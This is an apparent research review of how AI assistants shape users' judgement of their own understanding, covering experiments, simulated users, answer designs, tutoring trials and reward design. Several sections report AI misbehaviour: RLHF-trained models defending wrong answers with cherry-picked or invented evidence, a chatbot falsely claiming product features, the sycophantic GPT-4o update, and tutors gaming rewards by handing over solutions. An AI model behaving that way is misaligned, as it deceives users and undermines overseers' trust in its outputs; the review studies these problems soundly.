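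An easy test can hide overconfidence because users can't estimate their score above the maximum. A user who scores 95% can overestimate her score by at most 5 percentage points, however inflated her view of her ability. The problem grows as assistants improve, because assisted scores on many tasks are now close to the maximum. Fernandes and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical model by treating an estimate of 20 out of 20 as "20 or more". Harder questions are a better solution, but if they are so hard that everyone guesses the answers, the test no longer measures what anyone learned.

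### What recent evaluations measure

The experiment by Maier and colleagues comes closest to the full procedure. It included an unaided test, a group without AI, a predicted score and a confidence rating for each answer, but no delayed test. Participants underestimated themselves. On the six questions, those who had practised without AI got on average 0.93 more right than they had predicted, and those who had practised with an ordinary assistant got 0.53 more. The assistant may therefore have raised self-assessments slightly relative to performance, which would have made them more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

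This is some evidence against strong inflation, at least for fractions. But participants had correctives that people who let an assistant do their homework lack. They saw the correct solution after every practice problem, so they regularly learned of their mistakes. They also knew that a test without AI would follow, and fewer than 40% of those with the ordinary assistant ever asked it for a complete answer.

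Contractor and Reyes's results are also evidence against inflation. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than those who could not, but rated their knowledge about the same. At the end of the experiment, students in both groups underestimated their own test scores. Inflation could still be a problem for students who had ChatGPT write for them, whose gains had faded a week later, but there were perhaps six such students.

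Another approach is to test how people cope when the assistant is wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes comparing how often people are right before and after they see an AI's advice, using only questions on which the advice is wrong. The proposal draws on data from five earlier studies. In one, a tutorial on logical reasoning reduced people's self-assessment error by about a third (from 1.67 to 1.14), but they did no better when the AI's advice was wrong. An evaluation therefore has to measure both self-assessment and decisions, because improving the first doesn't automatically improve the second.

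Other evaluations with real participants measure what people believe about the world. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), speakers of English, German and Chinese rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Most of the ways models expressed disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares how people's beliefs and behaviour change after a conversation with a model and after reading static cards. Each design has the before-and-after ratings or the comparison group that a study of self-assessment needs. Asking participants to predict their score on a short test and then take it would take little extra work.

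Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, don't involve human participants. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants on six behaviours that affect users' control over their own decisions, using language models to write the users' messages and grade the replies. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 5 a persona and a hidden goal and has it play the user in conversations of up to six turns. Such benchmarks can show that an assistant flatters people or discourages them from thinking, but without human participants they can't measure whether it distorts people's self-assessment.

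### Can simulated users stand in for people?

A trial with 700 people takes weeks and must be repeated for each new model, while a developer who replaced those people with simulated users could test a dozen versions of an assistant overnight. But the results would be informative only if the simulated users matched the people they represent in how little they know beforehand, how much they learn from an explanation, and how far they misjudge their own understanding.

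Current models fail at the first of these. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that real pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly on average, while models told to act like pupils got nearly everything right. It also measured how far each group's distribution of scores was from that of the real pupils, with 0 meaning identical. A second sample of real pupils differed by 0.006, and the leading models by 0.63 to 0.77. A baseline that amounted to guessing was closer than those models, at 0.52. More capable models did worse, so waiting for better ones may not help. If the simulated parent already knows all about vaccines, we can't use her unaided test to measure what the assistant taught her.

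Simulated students don't learn realistically either. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave simulated students a misconception and then feedback. They corrected their answers about equally often whether the feedback addressed their misconception, addressed a different one, or only told them they were wrong. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such problems to the lack of a fixed record of what the simulated learner knows. An assistant tested on students like these could appear to be an excellent teacher even if its explanations were useless.

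Simulated users are a problem outside lessons too. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found them unreliable substitutes for people in tests of customer-service agents. In *ChatBench* (2025), a simulator greatly overestimated how often people working with an AI would get questions right, because it did not make the mistakes people make.

Training a simulator on records of real people helps it match real users. After the ChatBench researchers trained their simulator on real conversations about 237 questions, its results on 159 other questions came much closer to those of real users. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one learner's records, then checks it against other records from the same learner. Neither approach guarantees that a simulator would react like a person to an assistant very different from those in its training data.

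Self-assessment is probably the hardest part of a user's behavior for a model to imitate. A model playing a parent can output that it is 80% sure it understands vaccines, but it produces that number to suit the role, not from the feeling of knowing that a person can get from reading a clear paragraph. If the model has learned from studies like those of Fernandes and colleagues that people are overconfident when they use AI, it may show the same overconfidence with an assistant that doesn't cause it.

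Simulated messages are still useful for checking what an assistant does. Before their experiment, Maier and colleagues sent their assistant 55 invented messages and revised its instructions until it gave complete answers only on request and made no numerical errors. The messages had to be plausible for this check, but they didn't have to come from a realistic simulation of how a user thinks.

A developer who wants to go beyond that should first compare a simulator with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests whether simulated conversations lead to ratings of assistants similar to those people give. A similar test for self-assessment would put people and simulators through the same experiment with several assistants and check whether both groups overestimate themselves most with the same assistants.

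## Ways of answering that keep users' self-assessment accurate

If tests show that an assistant leaves people overconfident, its developer can change how it answers. The assistant can weaken a misleading cue, such as how easy an explanation feels, or give the user a small test on the spot.

### One question, six ways of answering

Suppose the parent asks why people need a new flu vaccine every year. A standard assistant explains that antibodies recognise a flu virus by its surface proteins, which keep changing, so last year's antibodies stick less well to this year's virus. It could also handle the question in other ways.

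| Design | What the assistant does | What this acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt first | Asks for her best guess in a sentence, then explains | Shows her what she knew beforehand, so she is less likely to think she knew it all along |
| Hints | Reminds her that antibodies recognise surface proteins, and asks what would happen if those proteins changed | Leaves the last step to her, so the effort she feels reflects the difficulty of the problem |
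| Explain-back | Explains, asks her to put it in her own words, and corrects her | Exposes the steps she can't supply |
| Quiz | Explains, then asks whether people would need a new measles vaccine every year, given that the surface of the measles virus changes little | Tests whether she can apply the idea to a new case |
| Stated omissions | Explains, and adds that the answer leaves out how experts choose the strains and how protection fades over months | Weakens the impression that she has the whole story |
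| Marked uncertainty | Explains, and labels the changing proteins as well established but this year's match as uncertain | Helps her judge how likely the assistant is to be right |

The first four designs make the parent do something, and she can judge her own knowledge by how well she does it. The last two give her information only about the answer, so she may learn that the explanation leaves out how experts choose the strains and still wrongly believe that she could explain the rest. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, doubtful wording lowered people's confidence in a model's answers, which is different from their confidence in their own understanding of the subject. Researchers seem not to have tested whether telling users what an answer leaves out changes how they judge their own understanding.

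Ward's research on search engines gives some support to asking users for an attempt first. People who attempted an answer before searching expected lower scores on a later quiz. The attempt has to come first because once the parent has read the assistant's answer, she can no longer find out what she would have guessed. If she guesses beforehand that the vaccine wears off, she can see afterwards that this was only part of the explanation and that she learned about the changing proteins from the assistant.

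Hints are less reliable for keeping self-assessment accurate, because a user can count a step she took with help as her own. The school students who practised with GPT Tutor may have done this. After giving hints, a tutor could set one similar problem without help, which would show the student what she can do by herself.

### An experiment with four assistants

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared several of these designs. The study randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to one of four versions of an assistant. Each participant used the assigned version to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

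The standard version gave one long, complete answer. A second version answered and then asked users to explain back what they had understood. Eleftheriou and colleagues call this "future-self explanations", which echoes some students' wish to talk to a more knowledgeable version of themselves. A third version added counterarguments and questions about plausible mistakes. The last version guided users step by step and withheld the solution, even when they asked for it, unless they pressed a button.

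On the concept task, people who used the standard version rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3. People who explained back rated theirs lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On the puzzle, guided hints produced the largest gain, with scores 1.14 standard deviations above the standard group's.

The hint result is statistically solid, but the explain-back result is much weaker. On the concept task, scores did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.16), or between explain-back and the standard version after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07). A bigger problem is that the published figures for the statistical tests of felt understanding are identical to those for the marked scores, for both explain-back and hints and on both tasks. Two different measures would almost never produce identical figures, so one table probably repeats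 part of the other by mistake. Without the right figures, we can't tell whether the difference between 4.65 and 4.32 could be due to chance.

The standard version also gave longer answers, while the others kept to a paragraph or two and had buttons for quizzes and summaries. One user of the standard version complained of "too many details". People might therefore have learned more from the other versions because the answers were shorter, rather than because of how they taught. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the standard assistant inflated anyone's self-assessment.

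Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining back brought felt and actual understanding closest together, and they describe these users as underconfident. But the users' average rating of 4.32 out of 5 is not a predicted score, so comparing it with the 79% of marks they earned can't show underconfidence. The comparison between groups is more informative because everyone used the same scales. Its result is in line with decades of research on explaining, and a larger study with predicted scores could settle the question.

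### Asking users to reflect

A simpler option is to leave the answer unchanged and add a prompt to stop and think. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*. They had 40 students spend up to 25 minutes researching how AI affects education with Perplexity, an AI search tool that cites its sources. Half of the students also received prompts that appeared to come from the software but were sent by a researcher watching their screens.

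Students with prompts covered 4.9 topics on average, compared with 2.6 for those without, and 80% of them pursued an idea through follow-up questions, compared with 50%. Six of the 20 students without prompts stopped within ten minutes, but only one of the 20 with prompts did. Four of those six had typed in only the assigned topic. When the researchers asked the early finishers why they had stopped, their replies showed that they had overestimated how fully the first answer covered the subject.

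The prompts seem to have made students take longer to feel they knew enough. Singh and colleagues did not test what anyone had learned, so it is unclear whether the students who searched for longer judged their knowledge more accurately.

One prompt asked whether there was anything the student did not fully understand. At least one student said the answers were so repetitive that nothing had been unclear. That may have been true, but this kind of prompt relies on students' own sense of their understanding, which may be wrong. Another prompt asked for a written summary, which is a better test because a student who has missed the main points will struggle to write one, but one student got around it by first asking Perplexity for a summary.

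Warnings may have a similar weakness. In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Elsayed and Verheyen, 2024), 90 students read a university's warning against using ChatGPT's text in assignments. Afterwards they rated their understanding of how ChatGPT works higher than before, whereas other students rated theirs lower after trying to explain it. The warning mentioned unreliable and non-existent sources, so its readers may have learned something. But it could also have made them feel better informed, and they did not have to do anything that would reveal gaps in their understanding. Neither task made students less willing to submit ChatGPT's text as their own.

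An assistant can also criticise its own output. Eleftheriou and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool by Sarkar and colleagues that follows each suggestion with a short critique noting possible problems or alternatives. The critiques led users to pause and think before accepting a suggestion. Eleftheriou and colleagues also cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people became better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI framed its explanations as questions. Both findings concern how people judge an AI's output, and someone could become much better at that while still overrating what she could produce alone.

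### Study modes

ChatGPT's study mode, Claude's learning mode and Gemini's Guided Learning are all settings for learners. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes study mode as a set of custom instructions, written with teachers and other experts, that make ChatGPT guide students through a subject and check their understanding.

OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students who were preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some studied with one of two variants of study mode, and others used Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems reduced some students' study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether study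 mode's hints and checks improve on a standard chatbot. The published results include exam scores but not how well students thought they would do.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a larger trial by Google, which involved 1,763 pupils in 12 schools over eight weeks. Pupils whose maths lessons included Guided Learning gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the control group, and those who were already stronger at maths benefited most. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. The trial doesn't show whether pupils knew how much they had learned, but Google plans to study metacognition in later trials.

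Gains from different trials are hard to compare because they were measured against very different alternatives. Google compared its tool with ordinary lessons, and OpenAI compared study mode with searching the web. Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment by Kestin and colleagues that compared an AI tutor with active learning in a college physics class, which is probably much harder to beat.

Independent evidence on the study modes is scarce. *TeachLM* (2025), from the developers of another teaching model, reports dozens of informal conversations with all three. The modes sometimes gave away answers, responded poorly to confusion, and used multiple-choice questions where open ones would have revealed more. No learners took part, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. No independent trial seems to have tested whether any of the three modes makes users' self-assessment more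 accurate.

That may change soon. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers on the causal effects of AI in schools as of November, up from 20 in March. In a study with nearly 20,000 Estonian teenagers, OpenAI is also developing measures of how students plan and monitor their own learning.

### What students do with a tutor

Tutoring tools that ask good questions do little for students who only want the answer. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI tools, several of which were designed to teach through guiding questions. Students mainly used the tools to get answers. When the tools were optional, students used them mostly around deadlines, and 59% of a semester's interactions fell in a single exam week. When AI was part of the course,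 students often pasted in assignment questions word for word.

Two of the tools came from the same biochemistry course. One would give the answer to students who pressed for it, and its conversations averaged 9 messages. The other kept asking guiding questions until students showed that they understood, and its conversations averaged 14.5 messages. The extra messages could reflect deeper thinking, or students repeatedly asking for the answer.

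Developers can easily miss this behaviour. Kobler and colleagues looked at ten recent papers that tested AI teaching systems with real students, and nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of what they had learned. If a system makes people overestimate their learning, those reports will make it look better than it is.

A tutor may even displace checks that students already have. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a trial at the University of Maryland with 30 instructors and 2,379 students. A randomly chosen half of the instructors added a tutor based on GPT-4o to their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was smaller (0.29) and less certain.

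Access to the tutor also reduced students' participation in online quizzes, discussions and assignments by 0.90 standard deviations. In a survey, students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users to say they now asked their instructors fewer questions. Students often discover what they don't understand by getting a quiz question wrong or talking to a teacher, so the tutor may have made their self-assessment less accurate as well as lowering their grades. This is a guess, since the trial focused on grades and engagement.

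Students in the Maryland trial rarely used the tutor to check themselves. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. An explain-back design would give every user this kind of feedback without their having to ask for it.

Pupils in the Sierra Leone trial increasingly used Gemini to learn. The share of their questions asking for a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) explains that teachers designed and led the activities, which may have mattered as much as the software. The pupils were also younger, the subject was always maths, and Gemini rarely gave them the solution, so we can't tell from the two trials which difference was responsible.

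Getting people to use a teaching tool at all is an older problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as its makers recommend. When 6,000 pupils in Arizona got access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins, half of them solved at least two problems a week, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation. The pupils who solved at least two problems a week did better on a later maths test, but they may simply have been more motivated.

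### When an assistant should do this unasked

These designs require effort that many users would rather avoid. In the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, the four versions did not differ significantly in workload, trust or user experience, so the extra work may not bother people much. But the participants were volunteers, many of them recruited through personal contacts, and the session lasted only 25 to 40 minutes. Someone asked to explain answers back ten times a day may soon tire of it.

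Eleftheriou and colleagues worry that people will abandon a tool that makes them feel slow or less clever. They also expect many students to stay with the general chatbots they already use. If a parent switches to another chatbot because hers keeps asking questions, she no longer gets any check on her understanding.

Letting people skip the checks reduces this risk, but the people who skip them may be the ones who need them most. Users of the version with counterarguments saw about 2.5 quizzes per task and answered only 0.8. They reported the least frustration, perhaps because they could ignore what did not interest them. In the study by Singh and colleagues, some students who were confident in their own thinking saw little use in the prompts, and others ignored prompts that interrupted them. Some users of the explain-back version did not realise that they were supposed to reply.

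Another objection is that the checks are paternalistic, even if nobody finds them annoying. An adult who asks a question has decided what she wants, and an assistant that quizzes her in response is treating her like a pupil. She may only want to know whether to book another flu injection, without wanting to understand flu viruses.

One reply is that a user who goes without a check has not really chosen to, because someone who overestimates her understanding sees no need for one. This is often true, but the same reasoning would justify quizzing anyone about anything, including people who understand the subject well. It also depends on the overestimate mattering, which it often doesn't.

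Developers have to choose some default, and none is neutral, because a smooth, apparently complete answer also affects how well people think they understand a subject. This is a good reason for assistants to state important omissions and doubts without being asked. Doing so takes a sentence or two, withholds nothing, and tells users something about the answer that they would probably want to know. Asking users to attempt an answer first, or giving them only hints, needs a stronger justification because they have to work for something the assistant could simply tell them.

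The strength of the case also depends on how well people choose for themselves. Contractor and Reyes gave students ordinary ChatGPT and studied their conversations. Of those who used AI, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain concepts; 9% had it do the work for them; and 27% did both. On average, students with access estimated fairly accurately how much it had changed their test scores, while students without access overestimated how much it would have helped. Many people can therefore use a standard assistant sensibly without being made to. But these students knew that they would take a test without AI and that their performance affected their pay. In one of the fraction experiments with GPT-5, most users said they mainly used it to get answers.

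The assistant should therefore decide how to answer based more on what the user will do next than on the topic of her question. If the parent asks what to do about a high fever after an injection, the assistant should tell her immediately and state any important doubts, because making her guess first could be dangerous. If she asks out of curiosity why the flu vaccine changes, the assistant can answer in full, mention what it has left out, and offer one question she can ignore. If she says she will explain it to other parents tomorrow without her laptop, the assistant has good reason to suggest a rehearsal, because they will rely on what she can say unaided. In a classroom, the teacher can decide that pupils get hints before answers, just as teachers decide when pupils may use calculators, but a pupil doing homework can always open another chatbot.

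## Training assistants to preserve users' calibration

Instructions can make an assistant ask users for a guess before it explains, but many of its habits come from training, which partly rewards answers that people like. If people like answers that make them feel they understand, training will produce more such answers, whether or not those people can explain the subject afterwards.

### How training on preferences works

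OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The company starts with a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant, and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

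To build a signal out of people's preferences, developers commonly show someone two answers and ask which is better. After many such choices, a second model, called a preference model, learns to give each answer a number r so that

chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with the same score should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. The preference model can then score millions of answers that nobody reads.

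Suppose the parent compares two explanations of why the flu vaccine changes every year. One reads smoothly, while the other has her guess the reason first and later notes what it has left out. She picks the smooth one because nothing in it puzzled her, and if enough people choose as she does, training on their choices makes smooth explanations more common. Nobody checks which explanation she could have repeated to a friend a week later, so that can't affect the training. This does no harm when the answer that feels clearest also teaches the most, but students in the Harvard physics classes felt they had learned more from the lecture when they had actually learned less.

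*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem more generally. How useful an answer is often depends on what happens after the conversation, so someone who rates it immediately is partly predicting what will happen. The answer can influence that prediction, so training can reward a model for raising people's expectations. When the parent says "I understand this now", they are also partly predicting what they could explain or work out later.

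### Do people reward answers that serve them worse?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' output, although it was hardly more correct. When training used a preference model built for the passage task, the share of wrong answers they accepted on that task rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

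Liang and colleagues found a similar result with a shopping chatbot and simulated customers. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose, but the value customers got from their purchases fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted.

The best-known case outside a laboratory is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, admits that it had "focused too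 much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's usual checks failed for much the same reason as the training. The users who tried the update in advance liked it, and the standard test results looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went with the positive signals. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

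Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three.

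Ratings also depended on whether users had noticed the harm. Conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings. When people had acted on the assistant's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted, ratings were well below average, probably because many of them were already expressing regret. People who overestimate their understanding are more like those with false beliefs, since they don't yet know anything is wrong.

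These ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model on 360 invented prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model was evidently less biased than the raw thumbs ratings, but it did not correct the problem.

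All of this evidence concerns false answers, flattery or bad decisions. None of these studies compared how well raters thought they understood a subject with how well they did on a test, so the claim that preference training inflates users' sense of their own understanding remains an inference. The closest evidence comes from tutoring. Kobler and colleagues examined student conversations in which each reply had a satisfaction rating, and found that satisfaction did not correlate with how well the conversation served its teaching purpose. This suggests that ratings don't favour bad teaching, but don't help developers find good teaching either.

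### A reward based on what users can do later

A developer could instead reward an assistant for what its users can do without it, and for how well they predict this. Let S be a user's score on a later unaided test, as a share of the maximum, and let P be the score she predicted beforehand. A simple reward is

reward = S − k(P − S)²

where k sets how much a wrong prediction costs. With k = 2, a prediction that is 10 points off costs 2 points, and one that is 25 points off costs 12.5. Suppose three assistants have these results:

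| Assistant | Unaided score S | Predicted score P | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.575 |

A developer who minimised only the gap between predicted and actual scores would choose assistant A, whose users learned little but predicted their scores exactly. Comparing scores alone wouldn't distinguish B from C. The combined reward ranks B first because its users learned as much as C's and judged their learning more accurately.

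The ranking depends on k. A beats C when k is above 4.8, and also beats B when k is above 30. Choosing k means deciding how much learning to give up for more accurate self-assessment, which no experiment can determine.

The formula can also penalise an assistant for teaching more to users who underestimate themselves. Suppose a user predicts 0.40 and the assistant can't change her prediction. With k = 2, the reward is highest if she scores 0.65 and drops slightly if she scores 0.70. Setting k at 0.5 or below removes this problem, but C's overconfidence then lowers its reward by only about 3 points. Another fix is to penalise only overestimates, but then an assistant would face no penalty for persuading all its users that they will score very badly.

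Developers would have to calculate the penalty for each user, because opposite errors cancel in an average. If half of an assistant's users predict 30 points too high and the other half 30 points too low, a penalty based on the average prediction is zero, but the average of their separate penalties is 0.18.

Errors also cancel within one person's answers. If the parent predicts seven right out of ten and gets seven, she may still have been sure of the three she got wrong. To detect this, researchers can ask for her confidence on each question and replace (P − S)² with her Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Brier scores are generally higher than (P − S)², so this example uses k = 0.5.

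| Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Brier score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88% | 28% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 61% | 91% | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Her average confidence is 70% in every row, so a reward based on total scores would treat all three as perfect. Only the first row describes someone who knows what to look up before she talks to the other parents. She should give these ratings before the test, for short descriptions such as "explain why one vaccine needs boosters", so that they remain predictions.

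### Training a model so that its readers judge it well

No published method uses quite this reward, but some come close to parts of it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to write paragraphs that help readers make accurate forecasts. They had the model write many paragraphs on the same topic, then had another model merge them into one that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it had appeared. After learning to imitate such summaries, the model went through reinforcement learning. A reader saw a paragraph and a related question, and said how likely each possible answer was. If the reader gave the correct answer a probability f, the model earned

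log f

The model's reward is −0.51 if the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, and −2.30 if the reader gives it 10%. As with the Brier score, the expected reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match how often the answers are right. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so a smaller model stood in for the reader during training. In later tests, human readers made forecasts that were right about as often as those of people who read text from models trained only to be accurate, and were much better calibrated.

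The method improves readers' judgement of how likely the assistant is to be right, but it doesn't address their judgement of what they can do themselves. Readers had the paragraph in front of them, and the researchers told them to ignore what they already knew.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models with a simulated listener that accepted or rejected each answer based on how confident it sounded. They hid the answer itself, so the listener could judge only the surrounding words. They ranked accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as the best outcomes, followed by rejecting a right answer, with accepting a wrong one as the worst. In a test with people, participants accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after the models were trained, and did not reject significantly more right ones.

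This listener-aware training also does not account for what the user learns, and it could make users judge their own understanding less accurately. The trained models hedged more when they were unsure, but they sounded more authoritative and added more detail when they were right. This helps a user decide whether to trust an answer, but it may also make her feel that she has understood a correct explanation when she has only found it convincing.

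### Rewarding a tutor for what the student can do

Tutoring research comes closer to S. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trained a model to generate messages that make the student's next reply more likely to be correct. But a student can reply correctly because the tutor nearly gave away the answer.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor for a whole conversation. A simulated student, played by another language model, discussed a maths problem with the tutor and then tried to solve it several times. The reward was

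share of attempts solved − λ, if a judge rejects the tutoring

with no deduction if the judges approve. They checked whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it guided the student helpfully. With λ at 0, the student's success rate rose by 36 points, and the tutor gave away the solution in 90% of conversations. With λ at 1.5, the rise was 21 points, and the tutor gave the solution away in 5%. The student was trying the same problem with the conversation still available, so being told the answer was as good as learning the method.

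A 2026 successor changes the test. In the method of Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, the simulated student tries a new problem that needs the same method, and can see only its own side of the conversation. Anything the tutor explained is gone unless the student put it into its own words. The reward is based on

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

so a student who goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible gain. The tutor gets a penalty instead of this reward if it states anything false or hands over the solution.

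Most of the trained tutors compared well with much larger models on teaching benchmarks, and the largest tutor raised the share of its messages that asked students to justify their answers from 9% to 22%. The new test did not by itself stop tutors from giving solutions away. A small version did so in 61% of conversations without the penalty and 31% with it, though the simulated student gained about the same either way. Giving answers away seems to matter more with human learners. In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who mainly took answers from GPT-5 later did worse alone than those who asked for hints, though participants had chosen their own approach.

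Macina and colleagues' reward doesn't include the student's prediction, P, because nobody asks her to make one. After training, the largest tutor also stopped telling students to try problems by themselves entirely, which removed one of the best chances for them to find out what they can do alone. Each conversation covered only one problem, so time spent on independent work couldn't benefit the student before the test. A reward that covered several problems, with a prediction before each, might restore this behavior, but no one seems to have tried it.

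### Getting real learners into training

If the student is a language model, adding P to such a system would take a line or two of code, but the prediction would mean very little, because a simulated student doesn't get a feeling of knowing from a clear paragraph. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that training simulators on users' real messages makes the simulators more realistic. However, *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulated users for this kind of reinforcement learning, notes that such messages don't record the thinking behind them. People hardly ever type "I now expect to get eight out of ten", so chat logs contain almost no examples of P.

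Errors in a simulated learner also matter more in training than in testing. An unrealistic learner gives one wrong result in a test, but training optimizes the tutor over thousands of conversations to do whatever that learner responds to. The tutor may therefore become very good at teaching the language model that plays the learner without getting better at teaching people.

Using people instead of simulated users throughout training would be expensive, but a leading developer could afford it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had 10,000 training problems and simulated eight conversations for each, so one pass through the problems would take 80,000 conversations. At the $3.40 that Liu and colleagues paid each participant for about 15 minutes, those conversations would cost $272,000. The delay would be harder to avoid, because if every update had to wait a week for test results, a hundred updates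 would take almost two years.

A cheaper approach would copy how developers already train assistants on people's preferences. A few thousand people would use various assistants, predict their scores on a test, and take the test some days later. A model would learn to estimate P and S from the conversation, and its estimates would supply the reward. Developers would then have to test the trained assistant regularly with new groups of people, because it might learn to exploit the estimates, as Wen and colleagues' models learned to win approval for wrong answers.

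Liang and colleagues offer another way to avoid waiting. Their method simulates what happens after a conversation and shows the result to the rater before they rate it. In their experiments, training on these ratings improved both satisfaction and the value customers got. For a learner, the simulated outcome might be that she tried to explain vaccines to a neighbour and got stuck on the memory cells. But predicting what a particular person will remember next week is much harder than working out whether a television has the resolution a customer wanted.

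### What a model might learn instead

This reward could produce behaviour that its designers didn't intend, because the quickest way to close the gap between users' predicted and actual scores is often to lower the prediction. If C's users came to expect 0.70 instead of 0.95, its reward would rise from 0.575 to 0.70 without anyone learning more. That would be an improvement if C had shown people what they missed. But if C had just kept repeating that vaccines are very complicated, people might give up on learning about them, and the harm would appear in subjects that the test doesn't cover. Developers would need to track whether people keep learning as well as how they score.

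Rewarding S encourages an assistant that can guess the test questions to drill users on them and skip everything else. New questions help a great deal. When Macina and colleagues tested the simulated student on a new problem, judges preferred the resulting tutor's messages to a human teacher's 78% of the time, compared with 56% when the test reused the tutored problem. Even new questions can become predictable if they follow the same pattern, so a developer would also have to vary the kind of task.

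Many users don't want to learn. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone with satellite navigation who forgets how to steer by the stars hasn't been meaningfully disempowered. A reward that always included S would push assistants to teach people who only want their email translated. For them, it would make more sense to drop S and keep some penalty for a wrong prediction, because the man who sends fluent emails in Spanish should know that he can't write it, even if he has no need to learn. The full reward would apply only when users want to learn or will soon have to manage alone.

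### What developers have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both use them in training. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats reliance as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, and notes that some people who ask for code want to learn to write it while others don't. It also says that people's trust in an AI should depend on whether the AI is reliable. Two of the judgements users can get wrong are how well they would do alone and how likely the assistant is to be right. The constitution covers both, though it says more about dependence than about whether people judge their own abilities accurately.

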